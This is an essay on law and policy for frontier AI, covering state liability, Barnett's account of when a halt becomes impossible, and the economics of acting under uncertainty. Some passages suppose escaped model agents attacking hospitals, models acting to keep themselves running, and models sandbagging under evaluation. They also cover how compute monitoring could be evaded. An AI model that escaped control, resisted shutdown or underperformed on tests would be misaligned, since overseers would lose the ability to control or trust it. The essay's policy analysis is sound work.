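Most of this law is about pollution, and AI may not fit it. The International Law Commission limited its articles to activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences", mainly to exclude monetary and economic policy. The harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity. A weapons stockpile qualifies because it might explode by accident, not because a government might decide to use it. If an AI system killed patients in foreign hospitals by sending data over a network to switch off their ventilators, lawyers could argue either way about whether that was a physical consequence. The climate opinion does not resolve this question because it concerns harm to the environment.

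The Corfu Channel duty fits better because it was never limited to pollution. International lawyers have debated for years how far it applies to hacking. In 2017 a group of experts convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn concluded that a state must act against serious cyberattacks from its territory, but rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

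A government that knows an AI agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital has a fairly strong legal duty to try to stop the attack, though some states would dispute even that. A duty to regulate the training of a model that might later carry out such an attack depends on an analogy with hazardous industry. The analogy is reasonable because in both cases the host state can inspect and restrain the operator, while the victims' state cannot, but no court has ruled on it.

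### A developer in one country, victims in another

Suppose a company in country A tests a powerful model on poorly isolated machines. The model's agents escape, spread through hospital networks in country B and cause hundreds of deaths. Country B wants to hold country A liable, and both countries accept that the duty to prevent harm covers software.

Country B's complaint would be about the government's own failure to regulate. International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to the state, but the International Court of Justice explained in the climate opinion that a complaint of this kind does not require such attribution. There is a precedent of sorts. After the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence in regulating the industry.

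Country A might reply that it could not have foreseen the attack. The Commission's test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so Country A is not excused if its officials or the company underestimated the risk. The drafters had argued about this for years. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls the debate over the gas disaster at a chemical plant that an American company controlled in Bhopal, India. One proposal would have presumed that governments know the risks of activities in their territory, but many developing countries objected that they had no means of finding out.

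A small country that only hosts a foreign developer's data centre could make the same objection today. A government with the means to investigate has much less excuse, because due diligence includes finding out which activities are dangerous. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it would also struggle to claim that nobody could foresee an escape from testing.

The hardest argument would be over what country A should reasonably have done. The International Law Commission expects states to take the care of "a good Government", and to take more care over more hazardous activities. Country A could not defend itself merely by saying that its laws gave it no power over AI companies. Britain tried a similar defence after a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which became a Confederate warship in the American Civil War. The arbitrators objected that Britain had overlooked its obligation to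 amend inadequate laws.

If country A had never inspected the company or required a risk assessment, it would probably lose. If it had inspected the company and required precautions that most experts thought adequate, it would probably have met its duty even though the precautions failed. For now, the lack of agreed technical standards makes weak rules easier to defend. This may change, because the climate opinion allows courts to consider non-binding standards when deciding what diligence requires. As governments endorse more standards for AI, a state that has none will find that harder to justify.

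The International Court of Justice does not require proof of damage to find that a state broke the law. Country B would need that proof only to obtain reparation, and would then also have to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. This would be simpler in one way than in a climate case, because country B could trace the harm to one company's agents rather than to the whole world's emissions. But it would probably also have to show that proper regulation would have made a difference, and much of the evidence would be in the company's logs. If the agents had also passed through careless third countries, several states might share responsibility, and none could avoid it by blaming the others.

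If country B won, country A would have to end the breach, which might mean passing the missing law. It would also have to repair the damage by restoring what it could and paying for the rest, but no government could do that after a true catastrophe.

Country B might never get a judgment, because the Court can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Both can also veto UN Security Council enforcement of a judgment. Other states would therefore rely mainly on diplomacy to enforce the duty against the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

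### The duty to protect life in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries and lets individuals take a government to court. Article 2 protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights interprets it to mean that a state must refrain from killing people and must also take reasonable steps to protect them from dangerous activities, including private ones.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) applied the duty to protect life to a danger that an expert report had warned of two years earlier. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, causing a landslide that buried the houses below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of the applicant's relatives. The Strasbourg court held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to life and had failed to take the necessary measures, even though a system to vent the gas would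 not have been an excessive burden. It also found the prosecution inadequate because it ended in tiny suspended fines for two mayors.

A government that did nothing about a test report showing that a model on its territory could break into hospital computer systems would be in a similar position to Turkey. But the Turkish report concerned one particular rubbish tip, and engineers knew how to make it safer. A general warning that future AI systems might escape control does not identify a particular danger, and nobody knows a reliable remedy. The Strasbourg court has also said repeatedly that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments.

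*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) involved a more diffuse danger. An association of older Swiss women complained that weak climate policy was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life, and did not rule separately on the right to life. Switzerland had failed to quantify its national limits on emissions and had missed its earlier targets.

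The judgment leaves governments wide discretion over how to cut emissions but much less over whether to have an adequate framework of rules. The association needed to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better policy would have prevented it. This reasoning could help people challenge a European government that had no serious rules for dangerous AI. But the judges relied on a scientific consensus about the climate, and there is no such consensus about loss of control.

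The Convention also has a geographical limit. On the same day, the Strasbourg court rejected a climate case by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. If an American model caused deaths in a French hospital, the families could sue France for failing to protect the hospital, but they could not use the Convention against the United States, which is not a party to it. European human rights law can therefore push governments to defend their own infrastructure but does little about models developed elsewhere.

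### The American exception

American constitutional law starts from nearly the opposite position. The Due Process Clause restrains what the government itself does to people, and generally does not oblige it to protect them from one another. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) involved a four-year-old boy in Wisconsin, Joshua DeShaney, whose father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received reports of abuse for about two years and had left the boy with his father. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the county had not violated the Constitution.

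There are narrow exceptions. The state must look after people in its custody, such as prisoners, and many lower courts allow claims if officials created or increased the danger. Neither exception would normally help the victims of a private AI company. The United States has ratified a UN treaty that protects the right to life, but with a declaration that prevents individuals from enforcing it directly in American courts. An American victim would probably have no constitutional claim even if officials knew that a developer was running a dangerous model and, like the officials in *Öneryıldız*, did nothing.

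*DeShaney* restricts what victims can demand from the courts but leaves legislatures free to protect them. The US argument is therefore largely about political and moral duty. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts on AI, US states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. According to *Call for State Regulation of AI*, Rubenstein also considers America's decentralised system "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". A company that wins over one legislature still has to deal with others.

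The argument is strongest for states where developers have their headquarters. California, for example, can regulate several leading companies directly, and those companies may find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. But Congress could override state laws, as the Trump administration has urged it to do. If neither the federal government nor their state acts, citizens cannot enforce a duty that is only moral. If California failed to regulate a developer and a foreign country suffered, that country's claim would be against the United States rather than California.

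### What a duty can do before a catastrophe

A ruling after a catastrophe cannot undo the harm, so these duties are useful only if they change what governments do beforehand. Courts can sometimes make governments act in advance. In 2019, without waiting for a disaster such as a flood, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to uphold an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

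That case took six years, and the Swiss women's took eight, from their first petition to the government in 2016 to their win in Strasbourg in 2024. Such delays are a problem even for the climate, which changes over decades. When Amodei warned about AI agents, he was looking ahead a year at most. Courts can issue interim orders much faster, but a judge would need convincing evidence of an imminent danger, and only the company may have it.

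Other governments can use the duty without going to court. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a country that might suffer harm can ask the host state for information and consultation before any harm occurs. The climate opinion goes further and allows any state, injured or not, to demand that another stop breaching its duty to protect the climate. The International Court of Justice based this on all states' common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. An uncontrollable AI system could also threaten every country, so the same reasoning might extend to it, but no court has said so.

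Due diligence still leaves most of the choices to governments. It gives them a legal reason to investigate frontier developers and to have some system of oversight, but it does not specify which models are too dangerous or when to intervene. A government that waited for a court to settle those questions could easily lose the chance to act before the court ruled.

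## When does it become too late to act?

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a dilemma in controlling new technology. At the start, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has become part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, city planners in 1910 could not have known what cars would do to cities, and planners who know today have to work with suburbs that already exist.

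In Collingridge's late stage, control is expensive but still possible. If a government bans the manufacture of a dangerous car, the number on the road falls as the old ones wear out. But a trained AI model is a file that does not wear out, and anyone with a copy can make more without a factory. A sufficiently capable model might also act to keep itself running. The late stage of AI could therefore include a point after which a government could not restrain the technology, however much it spent.

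*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what would make it too late for governments to act. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The paper addresses the narrower question of whether major governments could still restrain further development if they decided in a few years that it was too dangerous.

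### Fifteen ways to lose the option

The answer depends on what restraint would involve. Barnett assumes a regime based on an international agreement that Barnett and other MIRI researchers proposed in 2025. States would forbid training runs above a compute threshold. They would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and check that other states were doing the same. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models.

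Barnett describes 15 developments that would make this regime more costly or impossible, and grades each by how hard it would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | States cannot track existing chips; states cannot track new production | |
| Compute thresholds | | Training spreads across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less training |
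| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive on its own gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

The grades depend on how hard each problem is to reverse. A new leader can admit inspectors whom the last one turned away. Police could find thousands of hidden chips because the chips are physical objects, but the search would take years. Publishing an algorithm can't be reversed, because nobody can make researchers around the world forget it.

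These are Barnett's own judgements, and the paper gives no method for reaching them. A "reversible" failure could also have effects that remain after it is reversed. Barnett says that a state's refusal to allow inspections, or a successful attack on chip monitoring, could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. If the state later allowed inspections, the model would still exist.

### Training and running a model

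According to Barnett, a frontier model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. If one copy needs ten chips, someone running it in secret would have to hide only 0.01% as many chips as a 100,000-chip training cluster contains.

For this reason, Barnett's regime concentrates on training. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to extend their monitoring to small clusters that the regime would otherwise leave alone. They might also have to inspect what people run on their chips, since most chips would be running harmless programs.

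The contrast is less sharp than it looks from the chip counts. A few chips can run a copy of a model, but a large research project or cyberattack might need thousands of copies. Some models also become more capable when they compute for longer on each problem. Barnett concedes that if a model were dangerous only when it used a great deal of computation, its dangerous uses might be possible only on large clusters that states already monitored. How much a small group could do with a few copies depends on the model.

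Copying a model is even easier. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in a little over two hours.

A government might order the developer to delete a dangerous model, but Barnett argues that nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. Someone may have taken a copy before the order came. Even if the developer kept tamper-proof logs, an attacker might be able to reconstruct the weights from physical traces of a chip's activity, such as its power use. The developer might also secretly keep a copy, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider.

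Watching someone delete an AI model proves only that one copy is gone, whereas arms inspectors can count missiles and watch a crew cut them up. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and it is worst between rivals. If the United States destroyed every copy of a model that could break into Chinese military networks, it couldn't prove this to China, which might then feel it had to build its own.

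Deletion could still be very useful to a government dealing with a domestic developer. It would stop the developer from selling the model, and employees who kept a copy would risk prosecution. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single surviving copy could do. Barnett sets a very high standard by calling a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

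### How long a compute threshold lasts

A compute threshold works only as long as dangerous models need more computation than the law allows. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations (single calculations by a chip), and training a model with some dangerous capability takes at least 10²⁷, or 100 times the limit. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will have fallen by a factor of *g*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches the legal limit when *g*^*t* = 100, which is after *t* = ln(100)/ln(*g*) years. From then on, anybody could train the dangerous model without breaking the law.

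The answer then depends on *g*, and estimates of it differ widely. A 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computation needed fell about threefold each year, counting only pretraining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this rate to estimate that a model that needed 10,000 leading chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

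*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates *g* at about 6. It combines the results of 38 tests into one capability score for 179 models. Among models built with the same methods but different amounts of computation, the score rose by 0.168 for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of computation. The best models' scores also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what extra computation explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives ln(*g*) = 1.77, so *g* is about 6. The estimate depends heavily on the 0.168 figure, which came from only three families of models, and the full range was from 1 to 50.

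The highest figure comes from Scher (2025), a colleague of Barnett's. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computation that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach a given score. The median rate of progress was 16× per year, and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was 60×. Scher forecast only 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

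*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Yearly factor *g* | Where it comes from | Life of a 100-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 study of pretraining | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 years |
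| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 years |

Other estimates are near the low end. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three figures between roughly 3 and 4, one of them a guess by Amodei. Two to four years therefore seems a more reasonable expectation than one.

Scher's approach has some merit, because a regulator needs to know how soon anyone at all could train the dangerous model below the threshold. But the fastest rates may be too high for a capability that nobody has reached yet. They may partly reflect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, which can save most of the computation. If a ban kept everyone from building the better model, there would be no outputs to train on.

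A threshold might also slow *g* itself, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind. If so, much of the progress came from the growth of training runs, which a threshold would stop. That would help regulators, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the experiments were tiny and that the paper extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved in the year before the newsletter appeared, even though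 training compute did not grow much.

Governments could try to slow *g* directly, which is why Barnett's regime restricts research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. By this formula, halving research compute would cut the pace by 27%, so a margin that would have lasted 2.6 years would last 3.5. Cutting research compute by 90% would extend it to about seven years. But the calculation holds research labour fixed, and AI systems that do research would add to that labour.

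Lowering the threshold helps only temporarily. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Cutting a threshold tenfold keeps it useful for about 15 more months if *g* is 6, and less than seven if *g* is 60. Repeated cuts would eventually extend regulation to universities and small companies. In Barnett's extreme case, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and regulating compute would probably be useless.

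The disclosure started an argument about how much margin is left. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions that used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

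A limit based on results would not erode as training became cheaper. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without crossing the limit.

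### Why nobody can see the point of no return

To wait until the last safe moment to act, a government would have to know when that moment was. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. There is also no reliable test of whether a model is good enough at AI research to lead to a dangerous successor.

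Anthropic's statements in November 2026 show how hard the last of these is. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A document dated one day earlier said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and had full access to the model, and it was still unsure whether the model had met it.

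This matters for Barnett's argument because he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it substantially helps to develop catastrophically harmful systems. Barnett wrote in August that existing systems did not qualify. If Anthropic's expectations are right, a development that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse may be close, and people may disagree afterwards about when it happened.

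Officials also get their information late. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than before. The public learned of the change about nine months after it began. If *g* was 6 during that time, the computation needed for a given capability fell almost fourfold.

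How much time a government has to act depends heavily on why AI progress is accelerating, which it cannot determine from the published curve alone. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In that case, the fast progress might end when the backlog ran out. If AI systems doing research caused the acceleration, it could continue or speed up.

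Better statistics would help somewhat. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a government imposed restrictions at every alarm, it would soon lose support for them, but waiting for confirmation would delay its response further.

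Much of the evidence is inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens there, and proposes publishing the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. This figure would give earlier warning, but it would not establish what percentage is too high.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early, before clear signals appear. This rule for deciding under uncertainty needs its own justification. If nobody can locate the point of no return, it could be next month or decades away, and a government that acts at once in every such case will sometimes make sacrifices that turn out to be unnecessary.

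### When the politics close first

A government can also be too late if it still has every technical means of control but can no longer win support for using them. Barnett expects restricting AI to cause greater visible losses as companies, armed forces and individuals come to depend on it. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so even a rule that left existing models alone would cost them money. Voters may also resent limits on future AI if they hope it will cure a disease.

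This is Collingridge's original problem, and AI makes it worse mainly because it develops quickly. Barnett grades social dependence as difficult to reverse, which seems right. Countries have given up things they depended on, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, but it took decades. People would accept a regime that let them keep their existing AI systems much more readily than one that switched them off. This is another reason to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards people may already rely on a system that the government needs to stop.

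AI companies can add to the delay. Barnett argues that their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it. The companies already lobby against regulation, and in future could use their own systems to influence public opinion. Barnett cites a report that one AI company was apparently funding an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

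Barnett grades this influence as reversible, and in principle an election could reverse it. But even a temporary political obstacle can have permanent effects. If lobbying delays a law by three years and *g* is 6, a 100-fold margin will have disappeared before the law passes.

Companies do not always oppose regulation. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁵ might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and called such a rule reasonable. But a threshold that triggers oversight is much milder than a ban, so this is little evidence of how the company would respond to a halt. Barnett acknowledges that public opinion could also turn against AI because of lost jobs or criminal misuse. An AI disaster that fell short of catastrophe might do more to bring about regulation than years of argument.

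War between the United States and China would be harder to recover from. The two countries lead AI development, and a regime could plausibly start with an agreement between them. They could hardly negotiate one while fighting each other, and each would have a stronger reason to build more powerful systems.

### How much depends on wanting a halt?

Barnett's employer, MIRI, wants governments to restrain AI development, but a sceptic should accept several parts of the argument that do not depend on MIRI's view. Files are easy to copy, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. The evidence that training requirements fall several-fold a year comes mostly from people outside MIRI, including researchers at Google DeepMind, which has no obvious interest in making AI look hard to regulate. Even without Scher's estimate, a 100-fold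 margin lasts only a few years on the central estimates.

Barnett assumes that dangerous AI developed anywhere would threaten everyone, and therefore that restraint must be global and states must be able to verify it. Someone who expects the main harm to come from criminals using AI against particular targets might accept rules that work in most countries most of the time. Barnett acknowledges that the proposed measures are less useful to governments that want less assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or company reports.

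When it becomes too late to act on a dangerous model depends on how much risk of a surviving copy a government will accept. If it will accept none, it is too late once the developer finishes training. If it can accept a small chance that somebody kept a copy, it is too late only once the weights spread beyond the developer's control. That could be months or years after training ends, and in the meantime the government could still limit who used the model and for what.

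Barnett also describes the burden of keeping the option open as relatively small, but does not estimate it. One proposal would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power instead. That would be a minor inconvenience for some and a serious loss of independence for others. People who think a halt will never be necessary would bear the burden of keeping open an option they do not expect to use.

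*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case for a treaty to stop frontier development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from Barnett's institute. The paper observes that the case assumes states must decide now and developers will keep using current training methods, and that it leaves out safer methods that might replace them. The paper also notes that both choices appear reversible, since a state that signs can withdraw later and a state that refuses can sign later.

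Barnett's evidence shows that a treaty to halt AI development can come too late. A state can sign one at any time, but signing won't bring back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A country that withdraws from a treaty can resume development, though it may have lost years of medical or economic benefits. Because a halt can be reversed and the spread of weights can't, even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely has a reason to keep the option of a halt open, provided that doing so really requires little sacrifice.

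## How early should a government act when the evidence is incomplete?

A government that wants the option of a halt has to start tracking chips before it knows whether it will need one. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes a long time to gather and assess. Rules made early may be useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm.

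Better testing would help, but tests often fail to predict what a model will do in practice, so a dangerous model could appear safe. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well as other models on standard tests. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

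### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studying wilderness developed a theory of when to act on incomplete evidence. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a choice is irreversible and the decision-maker will learn more later. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with two periods, now and later.

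Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or later. In the later period, the dam will be worth 60, and the untouched valley will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The government will learn the valley's value before it has to choose again. If it waits, it can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 100 and build the dam if it doesn't, which is worth 80 on average. That is 20 more than the dam alone, and this difference is the option value. An official who compared only the dam's 60 with the valley's average of 50 would miss it. The government should build now only if having the dam in the first period is worth more than 20.

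In general, option value is E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], E[*D*]), where *V* and *D* are the later values of the valley and the dam and E means the average over what might happen. It is never negative, and it exists because the decision-maker will learn something and still be free to act on it. Fisher stresses that it does not depend on disliking risk.

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is hard to undo, like flooding the valley, so the theory seems to favour caution. But Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that policies can be irreversible too. If a government makes power stations install expensive filters, nobody gets the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to delay the policy.

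In Pindyck's basic model, a government can pay once to end emissions permanently, and the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. Because of this uncertainty, the government should wait until the harm is *γ*/(*γ* − 1) times as large as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require, where *γ* is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If the discount rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but a yearly volatility of 20%, *γ* is 2, so the harm must be twice as large.

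That result assumes that the government can always adopt the policy later. With AI, it might lose that option by waiting, for example if a model's weights spread in the meantime.

The theory also assumes that information arrives by itself. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had in mind a decision-maker who learns with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. This is only partly true of AI, since much of what researchers know about AI agents comes from running them. A halt to new models would slow this learning, though researchers could still study existing models.

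### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If so, some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

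In a simplified form, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's output this year with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of getting trapped. The bracket is the present value of what a trapped sector would lose, which depends on the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output (*δ*), the discount rate (*ρ*) and the growth rates of the two technologies (*g*ₒ and *g*ₙ).

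Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance of getting trapped. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen to about 8%, and the new technology is 13% more productive than the old. If the damage to a sector would be three times its output, switching at that point would gain it 0.13 of a year's output with the old technology but lose it 0.44 in expectation, so it should wait until about year 35. The whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology.

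If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster worse and makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters. Companies would adopt the technology sooner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

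The figures of 40 and 60 years come from illustrative numbers, and the paper urges caution in interpreting its conclusions. It also deals with a different kind of danger. In the model, a government can protect a sector by keeping AI out of it, but a system that nobody controls would not stay in the sectors that had adopted it. Years without an incident are also less reassuring about loss of control, because if today's models are too weak to escape, the fact that none has escaped is little evidence that a stronger one couldn't. The general lesson, that a government should be more careful with a technology that improves faster and does irreversible damage, seems sound. Actual adoption has been nothing like the model's optimal path. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that almost a billion people were already using general-purpose AI.

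### A worked example

A much simpler calculation shows what people are disagreeing about. Suppose that acting early costs 1 and removes a harm of 1,000 that has a 1% chance of being real. A government that waits has a chance *q* of getting a clear warning in time, if the harm is real, and can then remove it at the same cost of 1. Without a warning, it suffers the full harm. The average cost of waiting is

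0.01 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000] = 10 − 9.99*q*.

Acting early is better if waiting costs more than 1, which happens when *q* is below about 90%. If the harm has only a 0.1% chance of being real, waiting costs 1 − 0.999*q*, which is less than 1 for every *q* above zero. Even a small chance of a warning then justifies waiting.

The break-even value of *q* is (*pH* − *c*)/(*p*(*H* − *c*)), where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the cost of acting. The values below assume a harm of 1,000.

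| Chance that the harm is real | Cost of acting | Early action is better if the chance of a timely warning is |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | below 98% |
| 1% | 1 | below 90% |
| 1% | 5 | below 50% |
| 1% | 10 | never better |
| 0.2% | 1 | below 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | never better |

People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about policy, because they may differ about how likely it is, whether anyone would see it coming, or what would be lost by taking the precaution. Experts' estimates of the probability alone vary by more than enough to change whether a government should act early.

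Raising the cost of action after a warning from 1 to 10 would move the break-even point at a 1% risk only from 90% to 91%. Whether the early action works matters far more. If it removed only half the harm and nobody could do more later, acting early would cost 1 + 5 = 6 on average and would be better than waiting only if *q* were below 40%.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose there is a 38% chance that an alarm makes the government act when no harm is coming, the false-alarm rate Ho and colleagues found for their method of detecting faster AI progress. Waiting is then better only if *q* is above 38%, even at a 0.1% risk. A warning system is useful only if it is more likely to go off when the danger is real than when it isn't.

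### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. For an AI catastrophe, there are no comparable past events and no precise model, so the 1% is just somebody's personal judgement.

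Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They argue that a system that misunderstood its orders in disastrous ways would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

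They also think that early restrictions would do harm. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power, and the policy would fail if one company's weights leaked. Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most and governments would need more and more power to maintain them. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

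Acting early can also do harm by delaying useful AI. If that AI would have helped to find a cure, people will die waiting for it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably measure such losses. These losses would raise the cost of acting in the worked example, where early action is no longer worthwhile at a cost of 10. Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. A law that classed all insurance software as high-risk would cover programs that only read scanned forms, and companies might organise themselves around that category for years.

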